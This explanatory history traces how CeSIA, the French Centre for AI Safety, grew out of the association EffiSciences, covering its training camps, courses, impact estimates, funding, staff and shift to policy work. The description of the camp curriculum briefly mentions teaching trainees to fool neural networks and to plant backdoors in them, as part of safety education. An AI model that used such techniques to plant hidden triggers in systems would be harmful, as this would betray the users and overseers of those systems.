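# How CeSIA, the French Centre for AI Safety, grew out of the association EffiSciences

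## EffiSciences and its AI safety unit, 2022 to 2023

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), or French Center for AI Safety, is a Paris nonprofit that works to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence through education, research and policy advice. EffiSciences, a French association that had been training students in AI safety since 2022, set up the centre in 2024, according to a CeSIA appeal for funds. In its launch announcement, CeSIA dated the start of its work to ML4Good, the training camps that EffiSciences had created two years earlier.

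AI safety here means work on preventing serious harm from AI systems, including harm that could result if people lost control of very capable ones. The field is young, and much of it developed outside universities, in companies, nonprofits and online forums, mostly in the United States and Britain. A student in Paris in 2022 could complete an excellent degree in machine learning without encountering AI safety. People in the field try to address this through "field-building", which means bringing in newcomers through courses, events, mentoring and first jobs. Most of EffiSciences' AI work in 2022 and 2023 was field-building.

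### An association for urgent research

EffiSciences began in January 2022 with a purpose wider than AI. *Introducing EffiSciences’ AI Safety Unit* (Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, 2023) describes the association's mission as mobilising scientific research against "the most pressing issues of the century". The post, published on 30 June 2023 on online forums where AI safety researchers discuss their work, is the fullest account of the association's early life, but its three authors worked with EffiSciences and were raising money when they wrote it. They thanked five other people for help, including all three founders identified in other sources.

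The association had chosen three subjects: AI safety, biological risks (chiefly natural or man-made pandemics) and climate change. It was also interested in how French science chooses its problems. Andréoletti, a co-founder who was then a doctoral student in computational biology at ENS Paris, described a report in progress on "mission-driven research", or research organised around a real-world problem, with recommendations for the various French scientific bodies. EffiSciences was also running a seminar on the same theme and preparing its second session.

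EffiSciences did not give its three subjects equal weight when it sought funding. Around the end of 2023, it applied for money on Manifund, a website where charitable projects look for donors. It said it aimed to help promising researchers work on existential risks (threats to the survival or the whole future of humanity) from AI and biology. The application named a head of the AI safety unit and a head of the biorisk unit, Diane Letourneur, who taught a seminar on biological risks at ENS Paris. It did not mention climate change. Donors on Manifund care a good deal about existential risk and less about climate research, so the omission is poor evidence that the climate work had stopped, but it does show which parts of the association its leaders thought they could raise money for.

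In June 2023 EffiSciences had about 20 volunteers and 4 employees across all its subjects.

The association's base was the écoles normales supérieures (ENS), a handful of small, selective state institutions that prepare students for careers in research and university teaching. ENS Ulm, in Paris, has an especially strong reputation in mathematics. ENS Paris-Saclay's *Our Mission* puts that school's enrolment at 1,700 and defines its main task as training "for research and through research". The school also hosts the MVA, a master's programme in mathematics and machine learning. Dana, Ségerie and Berthet called it the most prestigious AI programme in France and expected many of its students to become leading AI researchers. If they were right, a few volunteers with access to a few lecture halls could reach a sizeable part of the next generation of French AI researchers before those students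 had chosen a subject. This was a large part of the association's appeal to potential funders.

### Founders and staff

Sources credit three people with founding EffiSciences or helping to found it. Andréoletti calls himself a co-founder. Two institutional profiles, the OECD's *Siméon Campos* and Foresight Institute's *Simeon Campos*, list Siméon Campos as a co-founder. He had worked on language models at a startup in 2021 and later founded SaferAI, an organisation concerned with AI risk management and technical standards. Tom David, a social scientist from ENS Lyon, played "a pivotal role in founding" the association while still a student, according to Knowledge4Policy's *Tom David*, a profile on a European Commission website. Institut Montaigne's *Tom David*, from the Paris think tank he joined in February 2023, says only that he "contributed to launching" it.

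Profiles like these usually rely on text their subjects supply, so there is less independent confirmation than the list of institutions suggests, although the profiles don't contradict each other. There may well have been other founders.

The same profiles describe EffiSciences differently. According to the OECD's, it conducted trainings in "responsible AI". According to the Foresight Institute's, it was a nonprofit for making research more impactful and had trained hundreds of French students in AI safety. Neither description is false, but "responsible AI" is a term used by standards committees and ministries, and a reader who knew only the OECD profile would not guess that the association worried about human extinction or worked on pandemics.

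By 2023 Florent Berthet was director of EffiSciences, and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (also spelled Ségerie) headed its AI safety unit. Berthet described himself on Manifund as co-founder of EA France and director at EffiSciences, which suggests that he did not consider himself one of EffiSciences' founders. By the association's account, Segerie had led most of its AI projects since the beginning. He had done research at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, and at the brain-imaging centre NeuroSpin. He had also been a teaching assistant at two intensive courses for people entering AI safety, MLAB in Berkeley and ARENA in London. He is now CeSIA's executive director.

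### Effective altruism and the first grants

Several of these people came from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many of its members consider advanced AI and engineered pandemics to be among the most important problems. Berthet had co-founded the movement's French organisation, EA France, and Andréoletti had helped start a local group at ENS. Jonathan Claybrough, a member of the EffiSciences AI safety team, was the speaker when the discussion group ai-phi held a session on effective altruism. The student group Altruisme Efficace ENS Ulm advertises introductory meetings and projects "at the intersection" of effective altruism and academic research, and EffiSciences' work could be described in the same way. Despite this overlap in people and interests, it is unclear whether EffiSciences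 grew out of such a group.

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder with close ties to effective altruism, recommended a grant of $9,600 to EffiSciences, apparently in January 2023, for programmes encouraging students to do research on AI alignment, biological risks and climate change. (Open Philanthropy took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki.) Its public list of grants has this one as "Existential Risk Programs", under a budget for building up the community of people who work on global catastrophes. Open Philanthropy had a separate heading for risks from advanced AI, which it used for research grants to universities and individuals.

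EffiSciences had four employees and could not have operated for long on $9,600, but it had other funding. Its Manifund application listed Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, a programme that made quick funding decisions, as its most recent sources, without giving amounts. EffiSciences expected its funds to last until the end of April 2024 and asked for enough to continue for up to twelve more months.

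Open Philanthropy's notice of its $9,600 grant described EffiSciences as "a university student group based in France", while the association called itself a nonprofit. Both descriptions were accurate, partly because a student society and a charity with paid staff usually have the same legal form in France, the association under the law of 1901. The funder's phrase reflected where the people came from. Students had helped to found EffiSciences, it recruited in student lecture halls, and ai-phi's *Effective Altruism*, the notice for Claybrough's talk, calls it an "ENS-led association". It was also turning into the kind of organisation that "nonprofit" suggests, with a director, paid staff and separate units under their own heads. The funder's label was reasonable for a grant of $9,600 at the start of 2023, but by the summer it understated what the organisation had become.

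### What the AI safety unit set out to do

The unit had two goals. One was to teach and guide talented people into AI safety. Dana and colleagues believed that France, like other European countries, had a large supply of potential researchers and policymakers who were neglected because most of the country's best students had never heard of the most dangerous risks from AI. In the Manifund application, EffiSciences went further, saying that France had some of the best researchers in the world, especially in mathematics and computer science, but no route into AI safety until EffiSciences began to build one. It also called itself the only field-building organisation in France for its subjects. These claims come from a fundraising document. France's strength in mathematics is hard to dispute, but the claim that EffiSciences was the only such organisation has not been independently verified.

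The other goal was to make AI safety a respectable subject in French universities. Dana and colleagues pointed to AI ethics, the study of the moral and social problems that AI raises. It already had academic approval, so professors could teach it and find research support without much trouble. They thought the most scientifically solid parts of AI safety could win the same approval. Young researchers could then enter the field more easily, since they would no longer have to choose between AI safety and an academic career.

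The argument depended on whether French academics would see AI ethics and AI safety as comparable. Ethics had found its place partly because its problems were already visible, in biased hiring software or facial recognition, whereas loss of control over advanced AI was still mostly a forecast in 2023. The unit therefore led with technical work that would hold up as ordinary computer science, and it could point to the Turing Seminar, its course for credit at ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay, as a sign that universities would accept this. In English-speaking countries, researchers from the two camps spent much of 2023 arguing in public over whether talk of extreme risks distracts from present harms. EffiSciences wanted good relations with the ethicists and hoped for a healthier discussion in France than it saw abroad. This was also in its own interest, since the first possible failure it listed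 in the same application was that AI safety, or EffiSciences itself, would get a bad reputation in France and talented people would stay away.

To connect its activities to these goals the unit had a theory of change, the term charities use for an account of how their work is supposed to produce the result they want. The June 2023 version went by the name ExTRA, for its four steps:

1. Exposure: students hear about the risks of AI and about the research on them.
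2. Technical upskilling: those who take an interest learn enough machine learning to do something about it.
3. Research: they move into projects, internships and research posts.
4. Alignment: the work contributes to making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, and to getting protective measures adopted.

Each step in this pipeline supplies people to the next. In its first year and a half, the unit worked mostly on exposure and technical upskilling, which a small team of volunteers and teachers could run with rented rooms and borrowed course material.

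Dana and colleagues reported that existing routes into the field were "clogged". The unit could interest students and train them, but many then failed to find a first internship or a place on a research programme. Introducing more students to the field would not solve this, and could make it worse by sending more people towards the same few places. They concluded that, since only people with unusual ability and motivation were likely to get through, field-builders should expect most of their impact to come from a very small number of students, and should look for them early. They also concluded that EffiSciences should start to supply some of the missing places itself. It already had one research intern, planned to offer more internships, and was considering a research lab in Paris. EffiSciences also put out a call for qualified researchers to supervise groups of one to three students on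 an AI safety project, for an hour or two a week over about three months. This gave students some research experience without anyone having to create a post, but left open what they would do afterwards.

The unit intended to keep to research for the time being and to leave the final part of the chain, "especially in promoting concrete measures in AI governance", to other organisations. Governance means the laws, standards and institutions that control how people build and use AI. Dana and colleagues did not name the organisations they had in mind, but there were candidates close by. David was working on AI policy at Institut Montaigne, and Campos was involved in writing European AI standards.

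The line between field-building and policy advocacy was never very clear. In the same post, they announced that EffiSciences would put more resources into AI governance over the coming year by holding training days, recruiting in schools of political science and technology policy, and encouraging technically minded students to work on policy questions such as the control of computing power or the design of safety tests. The two statements are compatible, since training people to work on policy is still field-building, unlike campaigning for a particular law. But the unit also wanted to help connect AI safety researchers with policymakers and to become a regular voice on AI risk in the French media, and these goals are harder to describe as field-building. Around the end of 2023, in its Manifund application, EffiSciences listed among its current goals using its position to influence French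 research and policy, "although with extreme care when it comes to policy".

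## The training programmes and what they produced

By June 2023 the AI safety unit had tried a residential camp, a university course, one-day trainings, hackathons, talks and study groups. Dana and colleagues reported on each and acknowledged that several had disappointed. The camp, Machine Learning for Good (ML4Good), did best by a wide margin.

### ML4Good

The unit usually rented a house in the countryside for each camp, where two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees spent ten days. Attendance was free. In a French flyer for an early camp, EffiSciences' *ML for Good*, the organisers asked for strong motivation, a little coding experience and the equivalent of a year of higher education with some mathematics. They told anyone unsure about the coding to apply anyway.

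Trainees spent most of the first six days writing code, for about seven hours a day at the start. According to the flyer, they began with PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, and on the first day used it to rebuild an image-recognition network from scratch. On the second day they wrote the algorithms that train such networks, then learned to fool a network with altered inputs and to plant a backdoor in one. On the third they wrote their own version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that uses the transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT. They then ran experiments on language models, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network). They spent the last three days reading AI safety research and starting a project. The evenings included talks and a summary of AI Safety Fundamentals, a widely used introductory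 course.

A ten-day camp is too short to train a research engineer. Dana and colleagues took much of the technical material from MLAB, a longer and far more expensive course in Berkeley. They made the camp shorter because they thought its main effect was to get people started. They wanted trainees to realise that they could be doing meaningful work within two years, and preferred to continue the teaching afterwards through study groups and hackathons.

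The camps cost about €900 per participant. After two camps in France, Dana and colleagues counted 16 of the 36 participants (44%) as highly involved in AI safety. That is roughly €2,000 per highly involved person (36 × €900 ÷ 16 = €2,025).

The €900 probably leaves out most of the staff time, because later camps cost much more. Open Philanthropy recommended £82,300 for two camps in Britain, and its *Effective Altruism Germany ML4Good Bootcamp 2024* lists a recommended €53,000 for a single ten-day camp in Germany. Carolina Oliveira, then on ML4Good's staff, told Gergő Gaspar in a 2025 interview that a camp for about 20 people cost €30,000 on average and that staff were the largest expense. If 44% of the participants in these later camps also became highly involved, the cost per highly involved person was about €3,400 at the 2025 average, or €6,000 at the price of the German grant. Either figure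 would be low for a change of career, if that is what "highly involved" meant.

### The Turing Seminar and the shortage of internships

The Turing Seminar was slower and more academic, with ten two-hour sessions. Segerie, its main teacher, wrote about a thousand slides for it. The seminar covered what the best AI systems could do, then how they might become dangerous, and finally interpretability. By June 2023 the unit had taught three courses to a total of 40 students. Five (12.5%) wanted to learn more, and two were going to teach the course the following year. Wanting to learn more is a lower bar than high involvement, so the seminar was further behind the camp than the difference in percentages.

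Dana and colleagues partly blamed the shortage of openings in research, which also held back people from the camps. Many of the best students wanted an internship in France but could not find one related to AI safety. The organisers of ML4Good had advertised its meetings with outside experts partly as a way to find future internships, but few were available. Programmes abroad such as SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, could not take everyone the unit trained.

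Several trainees went on to teach or organise instead, and the shortage of research posts may also have influenced that choice. The Lausanne AI Alignment group (LAIA), which grew out of the first French camp, ran its own camp in Switzerland in February 2023. This work helped the programmes spread, but it produced further training rather than research.

The unit kept the seminar mainly for its effect on the universities. Offering a course for credit strengthened the unit's relations with them and made later collaboration easier. Dana and colleagues also thought the course showed that topics such as mechanistic interpretability (working out the algorithms that a network has learned) were scientifically mature enough to teach. They advised other groups with a capable teacher that a couple of emails could be enough to explore starting a similar course.

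The unit also condensed the seminar into a single training day with less technical detail. It held three of these days, for 45 students, spending about €100 on food each time. It saw them as a cheap introduction and a way to find candidates for ML4Good, but did not publish how many students went on to a camp.

### Hackathons, talks and study groups

The results for the unit's main programmes, as Dana and colleagues reported them in June 2023, were as follows. The percentages are simple divisions.

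| Programme | Participants | Reported result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML4Good (2 camps) | 36 | 16 highly involved | 44% |
| Turing Seminar (3 courses) | 40 | 5 looking to learn more | 12.5% |
| Training days (3) | 45 | no figure | |
| Educational hackathons (2) | 150 | 3 highly involved | 2% |
| Talks | 250 | about 10 still in contact | 4% |
| Lovelace study groups (4) | 20 | no figure; the groups failed | |

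The educational hackathons were among the unit's first large events. In October 2022, about 150 students met to work on robustness under distribution shift, the problem of keeping an AI system reliable on data unlike its training data. A two-month remote hackathon on the same topic followed at the Collège de France. The two events cost about €12,000, or €4,000 for each of the three people who became highly involved, roughly twice the figure for the early camps. Dana and colleagues thought they had spent too much time and money. They wrote that if they did it again, they would hold a "thinkathon" so that students would work on the risks of AI instead of on PyTorch. But they credited the hackathons with making the unit known to French institutions.

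Smaller hackathons worked better for people who already knew the subject. The unit hosted four designed by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. It only had to book a university room, since Apart paid for the food. The unit's teams won three prizes, but by June 2023 none had finished and published its proposal.

The talks introduced 250 students to the risks of AI, and about ten stayed in touch. Dana and colleagues concluded that engaging people requires one-to-one contact. They also invited established figures to speak to researchers, including Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. They considered these events useful for starting collaborations.

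The Lovelace groups were the clearest failure. In November 2022 the unit put 20 students, most of whom had already attended an ML4Good camp, into four groups to work on AI safety projects. The members were supposed to hold each other to account in weekly discussions, which would reduce the need for mentors. Groups that met remotely had trouble finding times and soon stopped meeting. Some participants ran out of time or motivation once they were on their own. The groups could ask the unit for help but didn't. Dana and colleagues recommended that anyone trying this again set work for each week and provide a mentor at least every three weeks. They had more success with Friday meetings at ENS Ulm, where people heard a talk, discussed it and then worked side by side. Weekly attendance rose from a couple of people to about 15 in two months.

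Most of these students had attended a camp, so the failure is relevant to judging the camps. They were presumably among the more motivated people the unit knew, but some gave up within months without supervision.

### What the 2023 figures measure

To compare its programmes, the unit estimated how much AI safety work people would do in the coming months that they would not have done without EffiSciences. It expressed this in full-time jobs and called the measure the counterfactual full-time equivalent. Someone who was going to work half-time on AI safety only because of a camp would add 0.5, and someone who would have done the same work anyway would add nothing. Dana and colleagues illustrated the measure with ML4Good, whose two French camps scored 7.4 in total, an average of 3.7 new full-time people per camp. Across all its activities, the unit counted 43 highly engaged people, whose work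 added up to 23 full-time equivalents.

ML4Good was the most successful programme, but it accounts for just under a third of the 23. The seminar and the educational hackathons could not make up the rest even if all ten people named in their results worked full-time. Much of the remainder probably came from the unit's own team. The list of activities includes "Founding the AI safety unit", and Dana, Ségerie and Berthet explained in a footnote that they had counted the work its founders would not otherwise have done. That work is a legitimate effect of creating the unit, but it means the 23 did not come only from training students.

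It may also explain why Dana and colleagues gave two totals. In their summary, they wrote that the unit had reached 700 students, 30 of whom were already turning their careers towards AI safety, but they later gave a count of 43. The other 13 could be founders and volunteers, though this is not clear from the post. The 700 is also hard to reconstruct, since the participants in the table add up to only 541 and some people must have attended more than one programme.

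"Highly engaged" was a broad category. It included people doing internships or policy work, but also people who were still studying the subject, writing blog posts or helping to run courses.

The estimates are weak evidence of the unit's impact. The unit made them itself while raising money, within 18 months of EffiSciences' founding and without a comparison group. It had also looked for motivated applicants, and a student willing to spend ten days learning about AI safety might well have entered the field anyway.

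BlueDot Impact runs the AI Safety Fundamentals courses, a larger programme from which the unit borrowed for both ML4Good and the seminar. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* traced 342 people who had received places on the 2022 course. Eighteen were working on AI safety when they joined, and 123, or 36%, were doing so about two years later. Of the 105 who had entered the field since joining, 85 had already wanted such a career when they applied. The organisers believed that most of the other 20 would not have entered the field without the course. The course could therefore be given full credit for bringing at most about 6% of its students into the field, and some credit for helping others to enter it sooner.

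If the same proportion held for ML4Good, the camps would have been decisive for only two or three of the 16. That estimate is probably too low, because French students in 2022 had fewer other routes into AI safety and the unit's own measure had already reduced the camps' effect to 7.4 full-time equivalents. But that measure covered only the coming months, so it could not distinguish people who would never have entered the field without the camps from those who would have entered it a year later.

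The ranking of the programmes is more believable than the totals, because the same people judged all of them and the camp's lead over the hackathons is too large for a modest bias to explain. Selection could still account for part of that lead, since a ten-day camp in a country house attracts more committed students than an open event does.

### ML4Good after 2023

EffiSciences helped groups in other countries to run the camp, first in Switzerland and Germany. ML4Good's *ML4G is launching its first ever governance bootcamp* (2025) also lists camps in Britain, Brazil, Colombia and Italy. In December 2024 CeSIA reported that the camp had been repeated more than ten times, sometimes with money from Erasmus+, the European Union's education and exchange programme. It also announced that a separate organisation, led by Nia Gardner, would run ten camps a year. Gardner had helped to organise a German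 camp in 2023.

ML4Good later received larger grants. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025) lists £114,504 for January 2025, and Good Ventures, which funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, lists a further £709,496 over two years. Oliveira told Gaspar that ML4Good planned 12 camps in 2025 with two full-time staff. Each camp drew 130 to 150 applications for about 20 places. Segerie wrote in his 2026 CV that the camp had been repeated more than 20 times.

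The camp changed as it spread. It now lasts eight days and has a separate track for governance and strategy. ML4Good (2026) asks applicants to have already taken a first step into AI safety, such as a course or extensive reading, whereas the French flyer required no knowledge of the subject. Oliveira described a shift from students towards professionals who could take up jobs sooner. These choices are sensible if the aim is to fill posts quickly, but they make it even harder to tell what the camp contributes, because more of the participants were already moving towards work in the field before they attended.

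Segerie also wrote that hundreds of professionals had moved into AI safety careers through CeSIA and ML4Good. Twenty camps of about 20 people each would have trained some 400, so the claim is possible, especially if it includes people who took CeSIA's other courses. The CV gives no count to support it. ML4Good says former participants work at the European Commission and the UK AI Safety Institute.

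### From the seminar to the AI Safety Atlas

The Turing Seminar grew to about 100 students a year, and its teaching material became a textbook. Existing courses mostly gave students links to blog posts and papers, many of which assumed knowledge that beginners lacked. Markov Grey, the book's main writer, had seen about half the participants in AI Safety Fundamentals groups drop out by the fourth week. In an application on Manifund, Grey and Segerie proposed a single continuous text with consistent terms and summaries for readers who could not get through all of it.

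Ryan Kidd, who allocates grants through the site, gave the minimum the project needed to go ahead. He argued that student groups needed ready-made courses and that BlueDot should have some competition. But he did not know Grey or the proposed editor, Vincent Corruble of Sorbonne University, very well, and he thought the book would eventually need a permanent home. CeSIA now publishes the book as the AI Safety Atlas.

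In a later application, Manifund's *AI Safety Atlas*, the team reported nine chapters and more than 400 students in six months, and described the book's adoption as largely organic. But their breakdown listed 250 students a year in ML4Good and about 100 at the two ENS, so roughly three-quarters of the students were in programmes that Segerie had founded or taught. Outside use has grown since then. According to CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses*, one round of AI Safety Collab, an international programme, had 236 participants from more than 30 countries. CeSIA's *Impact* gives a total of over 1,000 students.

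CeSIA and Segerie have also become more confident in claiming that the seminar was the first of its kind. In June 2023 Dana and colleagues wrote only that no one else had taught academic courses on AI risks in France. In December 2024 CeSIA called its courses the first and only accredited ones in France, and added, with a question mark, that the seminar might be the first in continental Europe. The later application on Manifund credits Segerie with "Europe's first general purpose AI safety course", which would place it before any such course in Britain too. In his 2026 CV, Segerie called it the first university-accredited course of its kind in the EU, with no question mark, though he also wrote that "virtually no" European university then offered such training, which allows for exceptions.

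Neither the application nor the CV explains what had removed the doubt. The closest thing to a survey is in the first application on Manifund, where Grey and Segerie named courses they had looked into at Cambridge, Berkeley, Harvard and MIT. None of these is in the EU, which fits the claim, but they gave them only as examples. The wording also narrows the claim. "Accredited" excludes student-run reading groups, and "general-purpose" excludes courses on the safety of narrower systems, such as those in cars or aircraft. With both restrictions, the seminar may well have been the first in the EU, but CeSIA has not shown that it was.

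## The creation of CeSIA in 2024: dates, reasons, money and staff

Before CeSIA existed, the AI safety unit proposed a different institution, a research lab. Dana and colleagues wrote in June 2023 that they had an opportunity to open it at a top university in Paris. They also wanted public institutions to create research posts in AI safety, and hoped to fund projects with public and private money.

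CeSIA was first planned as a university lab, whose main work would have been research, but it became an independent nonprofit with advocacy among its core activities. Its founders did not explain how the plan changed in either of their two main accounts from 2024, an appeal for funds and a launch announcement.

### From March to December 2024

EffiSciences had told donors that its money would last until the end of April 2024. CeSIA has given two dates for its own creation, one before that deadline and one after. It wrote in its launch announcement of 20 December 2024 that it was created in March, but in its Manifund appeal that EffiSciences established it in May.

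The two dates may refer to different steps, such as a decision in March and the start of operations in May. This fits CeSIA's statement in the announcement that most of its work other than the older teaching programmes was done in the previous six months, or since about June. Somebody may also have misremembered. The two-month difference matters little, and neither date seems to be when CeSIA became a legal entity.

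For some time after May, CeSIA had a team and a budget but was not yet a separate legal entity. Nathan Metzger had been unable to donate through Manifund and asked whether there was another way. Berthet sent him to the donation page of EffiSciences, which he said was CeSIA's legal structure "until we register it as a separate non-profit". Berthet said that if he saw Metzger's name on a payment, he would allocate all of it to CeSIA. Otherwise, Metzger could email him the amount and date.

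### What registration changes

French law allows a group to work in this way. Under the *Loi du 1er juillet 1901 relative au contrat d’association*, people can form an association without asking permission or declaring it, but it has no legal capacity until they declare it. Two members are enough, according to *Associations en France*, a guide on the University of Toulon's website.

Under the *Décret du 16 août 1901* (1901), the people who run an association declare it and must, within a month, have an extract published in the Journal officiel, the French government gazette. The extract gives the date of the declaration and the association's title, purpose and registered office. Publication gives the association legal personality, according to *How to check the publication in the Official Journal* (2026) on Service Public, the French government's information site. Without legal personality,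 an association cannot open a bank account, sign a lease or receive grants. CeSIA needed to do all three, and until it registered it could do them only through EffiSciences.

Registration would also have made CeSIA responsible for its own contracts and money, under its own board. While it was legally part of EffiSciences, that association was responsible for both.

It is unclear when CeSIA registered as a separate association, because no notice for it has been found in the Journal officiel. This is only weak evidence that no notice exists, since CeSIA may have registered under a slightly different name. Service Public advises people who cannot find an association to check that they have its exact name or full registration number. By December 2024 CeSIA listed a board, which suggests that it had registered or soon would, though a project inside another association can also have a board. Outside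 profiles call CeSIA a nonprofit, but this does not show that it was separate from EffiSciences, which was also a nonprofit.

### Why the founders wanted a separate body

The founders said they created CeSIA to take on new kinds of work. They wrote on Manifund that public advocacy, which had not been a priority for them before, would now be a core activity. They had previously meant to leave the promotion of governance measures to others, but now planned to brief policymakers, write policy papers and work with journalists. They had already published an opinion piece in a major French newspaper with the support of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

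The founders also gave their technical work a new purpose. CeSIA wanted to work on projects with the organisations responsible for applying the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and to build tools that might eventually help put it into practice. The founders expected these partnerships to give them credibility with companies and public bodies. In its launch announcement, CeSIA linked research to advocacy more openly, writing that research could supply "new narratives" for discussing AI risks. CeSIA therefore chose its topics partly for their usefulness in persuading people, though research done for that reason can still be good.

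Both changes rested on CeSIA's view that technical solutions would not be enough, because their adoption depends on policymakers and the public, most of whom were unaware that AI could be catastrophic. It saw AI safety as fundamentally a coordination problem. France seemed a good place to work on this because it was about to host the AI Action Summit, an international meeting of governments and companies in February 2025. It was also home to Mistral AI and to offices of Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and its government had expressed significant reservations about the AI Act during the negotiations. France also favoured open-source AI, which CeSIA feared would make misuse harder to control.

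This explains why the founders wanted to do policy work in France, but they did not say in either document why they could not do it as EffiSciences.

The most likely reason for creating CeSIA is that a civil servant looking for advice on AI had no particular reason to think of EffiSciences, an association with student roots that also worked on pandemics and climate change. The name "Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA" makes the subject clear and sounds like an institution. The team was using the new name and raising money under it while EffiSciences was still the legal structure, which suggests that a public identity was more urgent than legal independence.

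Money may have been another motive. Donors who fund only AI work can support an AI organisation more easily than one with three subjects, and the team had a new project to offer them just as EffiSciences expected to run out of funds. The founders may also have wanted to protect the association's other subjects in case public campaigning on AI went badly. But the split could not have done much to protect the AI teaching from professors who disliked CeSIA's politics, because the courses moved to CeSIA along with the advocacy, and its executive director taught the Turing Seminar.

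### The first budget and the funders

On Manifund, CeSIA budgeted $338,000 for its first twelve months: $212,000 for salaries, $74,000 for programmes and $52,000 for general expenses such as offices, equipment and travel. The salaries covered seven posts, two of them part-time, which CeSIA counted as six full-time equivalents. This comes to about $35,000 per full-time equivalent, which is modest in Paris for people who could have worked in machine learning. Of the programme money, $50,000 was for research grants and internships, which the unit's trainees had found scarce, and $24,000 was for talks, round tables and workshops.

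The founders had already raised $150,000, or 44% of the total. This money covered a head of research, a head of policy and half of the executive director's salary. CeSIA did not yet have anyone for the policy job, and the posts meant for Berthet and another co-founder, Manuel Bimich, were still unfunded.

The appeal itself probably failed. Metzger complained that it had a high minimum, a short deadline and very little publicity, and his question about other ways to give suggests that it closed without reaching the minimum. CeSIA found money elsewhere. In December 2024 CeSIA thanked these main funders:

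- Effektiv Spenden, a German organisation that directs donations to charities
- the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund
- Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- a recently established Swedish foundation, which it did not name

The money was partly for general operations and partly for particular projects. CeSIA did not publish the amounts, but $150,000 could hardly have paid the staff it had by then for a full year. Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, which had funded EffiSciences, are not on the list, though CeSIA left out its smaller grants. None of the funders it named is French, so CeSIA was trying to influence the French state while relying mostly on foreign philanthropy, much of it from donors already concerned about AI risk.

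### Staff, board and advisers

CeSIA introduced five people by name in its appeal, and four of them had much the same job at the end of the year.

| Person | Role in the appeal | Role in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Charbel-Raphaël Segerie | Executive director | Executive director |
| Florent Berthet | Head of operations | Chief operating officer |
| Manuel Bimich | Head of strategy | Head of strategy |
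| Vincent Corruble | Scientific director (part-time) | Scientific director |
| Alexandre Variengien | Head of research | Outside collaborator |
| Charles Martinet | | Head of policy |

Berthet was still executive director of EffiSciences when the appeal appeared. At CeSIA he ran operations under Segerie, who had headed a unit at EffiSciences. Bimich had worked with the AI safety unit since its early days. Corruble, an associate professor at Sorbonne University, was the only one of the five with an established academic post. He was also a regular visitor at CHAI, an AI safety centre at Berkeley.

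Variengien was the most experienced safety researcher of the four co-founders. He had helped manage a research programme at Redwood Research, an American AI safety lab, and had written his master's thesis at Conjecture, a London company. He was also second author of a well-known interpretability paper that traced how a small language model predicts which name should complete a sentence. His OECD contributor profile, *Alexandre Variengien*, describes him as head of research and leader of BELLS, CeSIA's project for testing the safeguards around language models. By December 2024, CeSIA listed him as an outside collaborator, without giving a reason, and nobody on its staff list had the title of head of research.

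CeSIA had planned for one policy post, but in December it listed Martinet and three AI policy analysts, Jérôme Barbier, Jared Perlo and Su Cizem. The founders had warned donors that people with deep knowledge of AI policy and good connections were hard to find. Martinet came close to that description. According to the OECD's *Charles Martinet*, he has a master's degree from Sciences Po, the Paris school where many French officials study, and has worked at the French economy ministry and the European Parliament. He is also a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

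CeSIA reported 8 employees, 3 freelancers and numerous volunteers. It named 13 "starting members", two more than its employees and freelancers combined, so the list probably included unpaid members. Besides the policy team and the remaining founders, the 13 included a research engineer, a communications officer and Markov Grey, the main writer of the textbook.

The board had five members:

- Adam Shimi of Control AI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI
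- Agatha Duzan of Safe AI Lausanne
- Alix Pham of the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance
- Jonathan Claybrough of the European Network for AI Safety
- Milo Rignell of LightOn, a French AI company

Claybrough was also on the staff, coordinating a project to map AI risks and possible solutions. A board has to supervise the executive director, which is awkward for a member who also works for that director. Most of the other board members came from organisations that already shared CeSIA's concerns. Such a board can offer expertise and contacts, but it is less likely than a group of outsiders to question the whole approach.

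The three advisers were Claire Boine of Successif, Fabien Roger of Anthropic and Siméon Campos of SaferAI. Andréoletti, who had co-founded EffiSciences with Campos, and Léo Dana were among CeSIA's many outside collaborators. The announcement does not mention Tom David. CeSIA's policy team was new, but most of the people around CeSIA had known one another through EffiSciences.

### Nanda's objection and the turn to policy

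Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, read the appeal on Manifund and asked why such a small, new organisation was attempting advocacy, research and field-building at once. These seemed very different to him, and he asked how worried the founders were about spreading themselves too thin.

Berthet agreed that this was a risk and that CeSIA might eventually have to narrow its work. For the moment, he wanted to try several approaches to find out which had the most effect. He thought all three were important for nudging France towards more safety, and CeSIA had more than 15 volunteers to help. He also argued that the activities supported one another, because field-building brought in volunteers and technical work gave CeSIA access to public institutions interested in its tools.

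His answer was most convincing on field-building, which the team had been doing for two years and knew how to cost. It was also reasonable on research, since a few people were working on one project and could limit themselves to a handful of benchmarks if money ran short. It was least convincing on advocacy, which was supposed to set CeSIA apart from the old unit but had hardly started. CeSIA had talked to a few public institutions about technical collaboration, but Berthet wrote that it had "yet to engage on advocacy per se". It was still recruiting a policy specialist to do that work. Three or four volunteers and one employee, who spent about half the week on it, worked on raising public awareness.

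Parts of the reply also conflicted somewhat. If each activity feeds the others, dropping one damages the rest, which makes it harder to try everything and then cut what works least well.

By 2026 CeSIA had narrowed its work a good deal. In his CV, Segerie describes a team of seven, no larger than the staff of late 2024, working on three policy tracks. The French track covers domestic AI governance and influence on the G7, the European track covers the application of the AI Act, and the international track covers work towards binding agreements on "red lines", limits that no AI developer or user should cross. ML4Good, the biggest of the old programmes, had moved to its own organisation.

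CeSIA's appeals to donors had also changed. In a Manifund application for work in 2026, it proposed to bring AI companies' safety teams together to agree on definitions of dangerous thresholds, and to find a government willing to champion a UN General Assembly resolution on red lines. It told donors that they would be "buying speed", because the year's diplomatic meetings might be the last opportunity before AI capabilities advanced beyond the rules.

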